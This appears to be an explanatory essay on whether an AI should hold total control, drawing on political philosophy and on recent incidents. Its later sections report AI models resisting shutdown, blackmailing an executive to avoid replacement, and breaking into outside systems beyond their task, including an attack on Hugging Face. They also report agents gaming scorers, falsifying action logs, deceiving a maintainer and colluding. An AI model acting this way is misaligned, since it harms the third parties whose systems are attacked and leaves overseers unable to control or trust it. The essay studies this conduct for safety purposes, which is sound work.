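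An all-powerful AI also could not grant someone's wish that no one have the power to overrule them. Promising never to overrule this person would not be enough, because the AI would still be able to do it. It would have to give up that power permanently, and then it would no longer be all-powerful. So an agent can keep absolute power and respect everyone's wishes only if nobody minds its having absolute power.

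The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why someone might reasonably mind a superintelligence having total control, even if it never interfered with them. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. An agent dominates people if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not it ever does. On this view, a servant with a kind master is not free, because the master could turn cruel and nobody could stop him. On a rival view, only actual interference takes away freedom, so the servant is free as long as the master leaves him alone, and people would lose no freedom to a superintelligence that never interfered with them.

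Defenders of the rival view can point out that people are almost always able to interfere with one another. Any ten neighbours could overpower the eleventh, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody with neighbours has ever been free. Pettit's supporters can reply that the neighbours' power isn't uncontrolled, because the police would arrest them if they used it. This reply works for neighbours, but it strengthens the case against the superintelligence, because nothing could stop it from interfering.

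It is less clear what harm an unused power does. Servants flatter their masters and hide their opinions, and people who depended on an AI's goodwill might do the same. But if people were completely certain that the AI would never interfere, they would have no reason to flatter it. Pettit's remaining complaint would be about their status, not about anything that happened to them.

Nobody could be that certain in practice. Suppose the AI's goodwill has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, independently of other years. The chance that it fails within a century is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Someone who cares only about actual interference should therefore also want a check on the AI. The two theories differ on whether an unused power wrongs anyone, but at this level of risk they have much the same practical implications.

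Bales thinks that AIs with enough power to take over would probably dominate people in Pettit's sense. One possible exception is a group of AIs that set up institutions to limit what any of them could do to people. People might then be safe, but they would owe their safety to the AIs.

### Authority whose reasons nobody can follow

Democracies limit and supervise powerful institutions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers whether that could work for a superintelligence. In Rost's hypothetical case, a constitution gives the AI authority over a single area, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. People can overrule or dissolve it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI is honestly trying to do its job. Rost still thinks the arrangement would fail some of the basic tests of legitimate government,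 because those tests depend on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it can be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can accept a reason only if they can understand it. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people cannot understand. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although its developer kept its workings secret. The developer could have solved that problem by publishing the program's workings. People might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if it published every step.

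People often accept advice they don't understand, such as a doctor's. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's record alone. Central banks can pass this test, because legislators can see whether inflation is close to its target. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it might be able to influence the figures people use to judge it.

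Central bankers also publish minutes, answer questions in parliament and can lose their jobs, so if one of these checks fails, another may still work. Rost argues that all such checks on a superintelligence would tend to fail together, because each depends on overseers who can tell good work from bad.

Even an excellent record might not give a superintelligent AI the right to rule. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best has that right. A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but this does not entitle her to lock his fridge.

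Rost considers the objection that a ruler defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail these tests, because they come from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that a superintelligence could pass them.

A better response might be to question how much of the AI's work has to be beyond our understanding. People can often check an answer they could never have found, as with a crossword clue. If the AI could act only on plans people could check, it would lose only part of its advantage. This would work better for a bridge design than for a pension policy whose effects take forty years to appear.

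A limited mandate might also grow. Voters who saw the AI do one job well could keep giving it more. It might exceed its powers in a pandemic and be so effective that people approved afterwards. The AI could gain total control through a series of legal votes, without seizing power. Rost thinks better institutions might prevent this, such as independent reviewers who enforce the mandate or several superintelligences that check one another. But Rost sees no existing theory that explains what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of a ruler so much more capable than they are.

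### Sharing the future with people who want something else

People who warn against an AI taking total control do not always object to total control itself. Carlsmith observes that in Yudkowsky's account of AI risk, humans and AIs both aspire to extreme control over the universe. Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is about how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek or share power.

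In a 2024 lecture on the series, Carlsmith traces the wish for control to what he calls "deep atheism", a mistrust of both nature and intelligence. On this view, if no benevolent being arranges the world, events left to themselves will mostly produce nothing of value. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because a cleverer mind pursues its own values more effectively. Competition doesn't help either, because it rewards power and so favors anyone willing to sacrifice goodness for it. A person who trusts none of these will want to steer the future personally, and will see anyone with different values as a threat.

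Carlsmith points out that the reasoning behind worries about AI risk also sets people against one another, though writers on the subject tend to treat humanity as a single team. Libertarians and utilitarians can agree on many policies today, but they might agree on very little if they could rearrange every atom in the universe. If a slight error in an AI's values would ruin the future, so might the slight differences between your values and your mother's, once one of you had the powers of a superintelligence.

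Suppose someone rates a future shaped by their own values at 100, one shaped by a close friend's values at 2, and one full of paperclips at 0. This person has nearly as much reason to take control from the friend as from an AI that would make the paperclips. Most people would find that conclusion repugnant. One can avoid it by denying that small differences in values matter so much, as Grace does, or by holding that the friend is entitled to a say even if the future turns out worse by one's own standards.

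Anyone who believes in such entitlements can object to total control whatever the AI's values are. The objection would apply to an AI with excellent values that consulted nobody, and to a person who used an obedient AI to rule everyone else. Carlsmith offers the series more as an exploration than as a defence of one thesis. He also emphasises that nobody needs a theory of control, or any philosophy, to object to being killed by an AI.

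### Claimants beyond humanity

Humans might not be the only ones with a claim on what a superintelligence controls. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whoever's preferences prevail at the largest scale of existence. The host might consist of ancient alien civilisations, their superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because one could exist in several ways. If the universe is infinite, for example, it probably contains infinitely many civilisations far more advanced than ours.

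The members of the host might have norms for dealing with one another and with newcomers, somewhat as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect these norms and to build superintelligence that did so too. Respecting them would be prudent, because the host might be able to affect things we care about, and it might also be a moral duty. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it against their will. Beings who know far more than we do about everything else may also know more about morality.

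An AI that could overpower everyone on Earth might therefore still be a junior member of a much larger society. Taking every star within reach could be wrong even if every human approved. A "good cosmic citizen", as Bostrom calls it, might be free to use some resources for its own purposes, but it would not insist on its own idea of a fair share. That society might allocate votes by person, by civilisation or even by joule of energy, and a newcomer would have no right to impose the system it preferred.

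Nobody knows what the cosmic host wants. Unlike the passengers on the train, who have said they want the window open, the host has said nothing that we know of. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable and argues that it needs better support for its assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want, and about whether their thinking would converge. Bostrom suggests that we could keep resources in reserve until we know more. That is sensible even if there is no host, since a star that an AI has used up is no longer available to anyone.

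It is also unclear why the host's preferences would create entitlements. The passengers' wishes count even though the passengers are weaker than the person who wants the window shut. If the host's wishes count because the host is stronger, the reasoning is the same as Hobbes's argument that irresistible power carries a right to rule, and a superintelligence could use it against us. Bostrom offers other grounds, including the possibility that cosmic norms are part of what morality is, but they depend on disputed theories of ethics.

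### Giving up control by choice

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever voluntarily hand control to a superintelligence. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will safely hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, and think people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

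Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI but added that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than the AI would. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

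Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

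All three executives therefore say publicly that people should stay in charge, but they disagree partly about what that requires. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, since a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and can get out. But governing consists largely of tasks, and a society that delegated enough of them might no longer be able to manage without the AI or judge what it was doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

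A voluntary handover of control to an AI would at least mean that people had been consulted. But a majority that voted for it would also be giving up control on behalf of those who voted against it and people not yet born. If the AI later became impossible to remove, even those who had voted in favour could not take back control.

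## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

People deciding how much control to give AI systems can look at what these systems do with the access they already have. Researchers have run experiments on this since 2025. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### What would count as evidence

An AI can break a rule without seeking power. A student who steals the answers to an exam wants a better mark, and a student who breaks a door while running to the exam is just careless. But if a student copied the school's master key, used it to cheat in every subject and kept it after the exams, we would suspect they wanted more than a mark.

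An AI would show signs of seeking power if it acquired more access or resources than its task needed, did so across unrelated tasks, and kept them after the task was finished. None of these signs is conclusive alone. An AI might take too much because it misjudged what it needed, or keep a password because nobody told it to delete it.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), it gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite instructions not to. In some versions of the experiment, the rate of interference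 reached 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had to guess which mattered more. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. A system determined to stay on would have little reason to stop interfering because of a clearer instruction. So although the interference looks like the self-protection of Omohundro's chess machine, it is better evidence that models can put finishing a task ahead of a safety instruction. That is worrying for a different reason, because people often give unclear instructions.

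In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models would use means that nobody had asked for. Each model handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Critics mainly object that the researchers contrived the situation, leaving the model few other ways to protect itself and putting the compromising facts in front of it. The model might also have been playing along with an obvious fiction. But in a version where it stated whether it thought the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and under 7% of those where it said it was being tested.

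### Teams that do what their members would not

Both of those experiments tested one AI at a time. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the AIs were consultants to a simulated client that could make more money by harming people. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. The other two were software projects, such as a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping misinformation low.

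The teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics in all 12 tasks. One of the widest gaps was in a task about a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target the most profitable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents running on the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, with a plan to find customers in low-income areas and keep them borrowing through automatic refinancing offers.

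This did not require any agent on the team to be greedy. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the whole problem. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations.

The result depends heavily on the model. The gap in ethics was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic tested specifically for safety as an agent. Models from other companies also showed a smaller gap, though they started from a lower ethical standard. The researchers also designed the software tasks so that no solution could fully meet both goals.

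The study measures how readily AIs trade ethics for profit, not whether they want power. But the groups of AIs it tested were less careful than their members, and proposals to have AIs check one another depend on a group being at least as careful as its members.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

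An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that cheated had usually been given one of these. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

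The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR thinks they joined in because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments for the group that could have made them fail their own exercises. One of the most active agents considered running such an experiment but cancelled it because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

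The agents gained more access than their exercises needed, and by the end of the period METR studied, they had administrator rights over a system that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. There is less evidence that they wanted this access for anything except ExploitGym. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. An agent that wanted access in case it proved useful later would have had a reason to keep it. A later group of agents found the same message board and adopted some of the first group's methods, but only after the period METR examined.

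At least a fifth of the agents in METR's records showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, none of them about how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR's account of what the agents did is therefore more reliable than its account of why they did it.

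### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case and assessed what had gone wrong. In each case, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

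The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public code library and then entered a real security company's database. Along the way, it needed a phone number to register an account, so it looked for money to buy one. Nobody had asked the model to get money, which makes this a small example of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

Anthropic first explained that the models had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation, but later decided that this explanation relied too much on what the models said they believed. The investigators reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence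 without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It calls this biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to cause harm for the sake of a task recklessness.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. When the investigators added clues that it didn't have permission, it attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task and finding that it couldn't. Its attempt to quit suggests that it didn't want access for its own sake.

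Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide their actions. If that is right, these cases are closer to carelessness than to power-seeking, though the carelessness favoured finishing the task. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Another case is harder to put down to carelessness. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, described a case from the institute's testing in a November lecture. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that a Claude agent in this case submitted malicious code to a software project and then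 tried to hide this from the project's maintainer, and that a second agent posed as an ordinary user to make the request look reasonable. The goal may still have been only to complete the test, but the plan had come to include deceiving the maintainer.

### Seeking power or seeking a score

Some observers think the July attack was an early form of instrumental power-seeking. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they sought allies, information and administrator rights because these would help. No person had told them to do this, and it broke the rules they had been given. An agent that applied the same reasoning to a larger goal could seek much more.

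Others think the agents were only seeking a score. A score-seeker wants high marks from whatever is grading its present work, regardless of its instructions or the side effects, and has no plans for the world after that. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists two lessons for alignment that fit this reading: that reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success, is a common problem in training and testing, and that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. Arepo objects to explaining the attack by instrumental convergence and wants to replace that idea with a more grounded framework.

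Applying the takeover inequality to a single exercise shows how much a score-seeker might do without any wider ambition. If the exercise is impossible, an honest attempt earns no marks, so an agent that loses nothing by being caught does better to cheat, even with a 2% chance of success. If the testers gave half marks for correctly reporting that an exercise is impossible, the agent would cheat only if it thought its chance of success was above 50%. So the high proportion of impossible exercises may explain much of the behaviour, and a better test might have prevented some of it.

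But an agent that cared only about its own score would not have risked that score to help others. Some of the agents that took these risks thought they had already been disqualified and so had little to lose, but others apparently acted for the group. According to one researcher METR spoke to, OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases. The agents may have been pursuing the group's score, or some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions.

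A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a fair point about both readings. Score-seeking is a motive inferred from what the agents did, not observed directly. The path from score-seeking to lasting power-seeking and a takeover is coherent, but the incident does not establish it.

### How gaming a test could lead to a takeover

Even if the agents were only seeking a score, they might become dangerous as they grew more capable. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. In an interview with Patel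 (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year at around 10% rather than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went at full speed without precautions.

Field connects his warning to the way developers train AI. Training rewards a system for high scores, which is not the same as teaching it to help people, and more complex systems are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

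This kind of cheating could lead to a takeover because people who discover it can cancel the AI's result, repair the test or retrain the AI. A weak AI can do little to stop them except hide the evidence. A much stronger one might make its score more secure by taking control of the grading system and of anyone who could change it. Like Bostrom's paperclip counter after it has finished its pile, it would then have a reason to guard what it had achieved.

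Not every AI that seeks high scores would attempt a takeover. If an AI cares only about the score it gets when its task ends, it has no reason to protect that score later. A high score is also easy for people to give, so in principle they could always offer the AI a better deal than a risky takeover. But developers use scores to train the AI. If they gave full scores for everything, training would no longer improve it, so they have a strong reason not to offer that deal.

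Christiano's figures also depend on how fast AI improves. He told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Someone who agrees with him about where score-seeking leads could still put the risk over the next year much lower if they expect slower progress or better training methods. Christiano thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

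### Observations that would separate the readings

Researchers could start by giving agents tasks they can solve honestly, while leaving access they don't need within reach. An agent seeking only a high score would have little reason to take that access. An agent that collected passwords anyway, and also did so when planning a holiday or editing a report, would look much more like one seeking power.

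They could also make the scorer impossible to influence and show the agents exactly how it works. If METR is right about the motive for the July attack, most of the agents would then leave Hugging Face alone. If they kept attacking, they must have had another motive.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the AI would have resisted being turned off if shutdown would have kept it from getting a good score. The answer would show how far the AI was willing to go, but not whether it was seeking a score or power, because either goal would give it a reason to resist in the middle of a test. A better experiment would be to turn the agent off after its score was final, when only an agent with some further goal would have a reason to object.

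Investigators could use the same experiment to check whether the agent left anything behind for later use, such as hidden copies of passwords. They would also have to find out whether it had planned this, because the July message board outlasted many of the agents that used it, and no one has shown that they meant it to.

Another experiment could assign a copy of the same model to guard the other agents and reward it for accurate reports. A guard that optimized only for its own score should report the other agents. A guard that covered for them would suggest either a shared goal or a habit of cooperation, so the experiment would work best with models that had never trained in teams.

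In all these experiments, researchers could easily mistake Taylor's misguided power-seeker for a rational one, since it might also collect passwords, but with no sensible use for them. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how training had shaped the model. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these and investigate the most serious ones to find the underlying motives and how training and deployment produced them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, so researchers have many cases to compare.

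### From present systems to a superintelligence

The July attack makes GPT-4o's sensible answers to Thorstad about curing cancer less reassuring. The agents in July also understood that what they were doing was wrong and outside their task, yet more than 90% of those already established on the message board quickly joined in. Knowing what people wanted was not enough to restrain them, at least when they were trying to pass a hacking test.

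Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve this. Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, since copies of it did so when they looked at the evidence without the rest of the task. Its judgement failed because it had a task to finish. A more capable model with the same bias might be better at finding reasons to continue. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded one of the company's automated monitors that the environment was simulated.

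Training may reduce such behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this means for their behaviour in the real world, and it had not learned from its pre-release tests how serious the problem was in the earlier models.

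Conclusions about total control are even harder to draw. None of these systems had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so their not trying is weak evidence of what a system would do if it faced what Carlsmith calls an easy takeover.

Good behaviour is still some evidence that a model is safe. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that a dangerous model would misbehave in our tests 60% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time, through carelessness. The chance that the model is dangerous then rises from 50% to 75% if it misbehaves, and falls to about 33% if it behaves well. But if a dangerous model were clever enough to misbehave in tests only as often as a safe one, the chance would stay at 50% however the model behaved in them.
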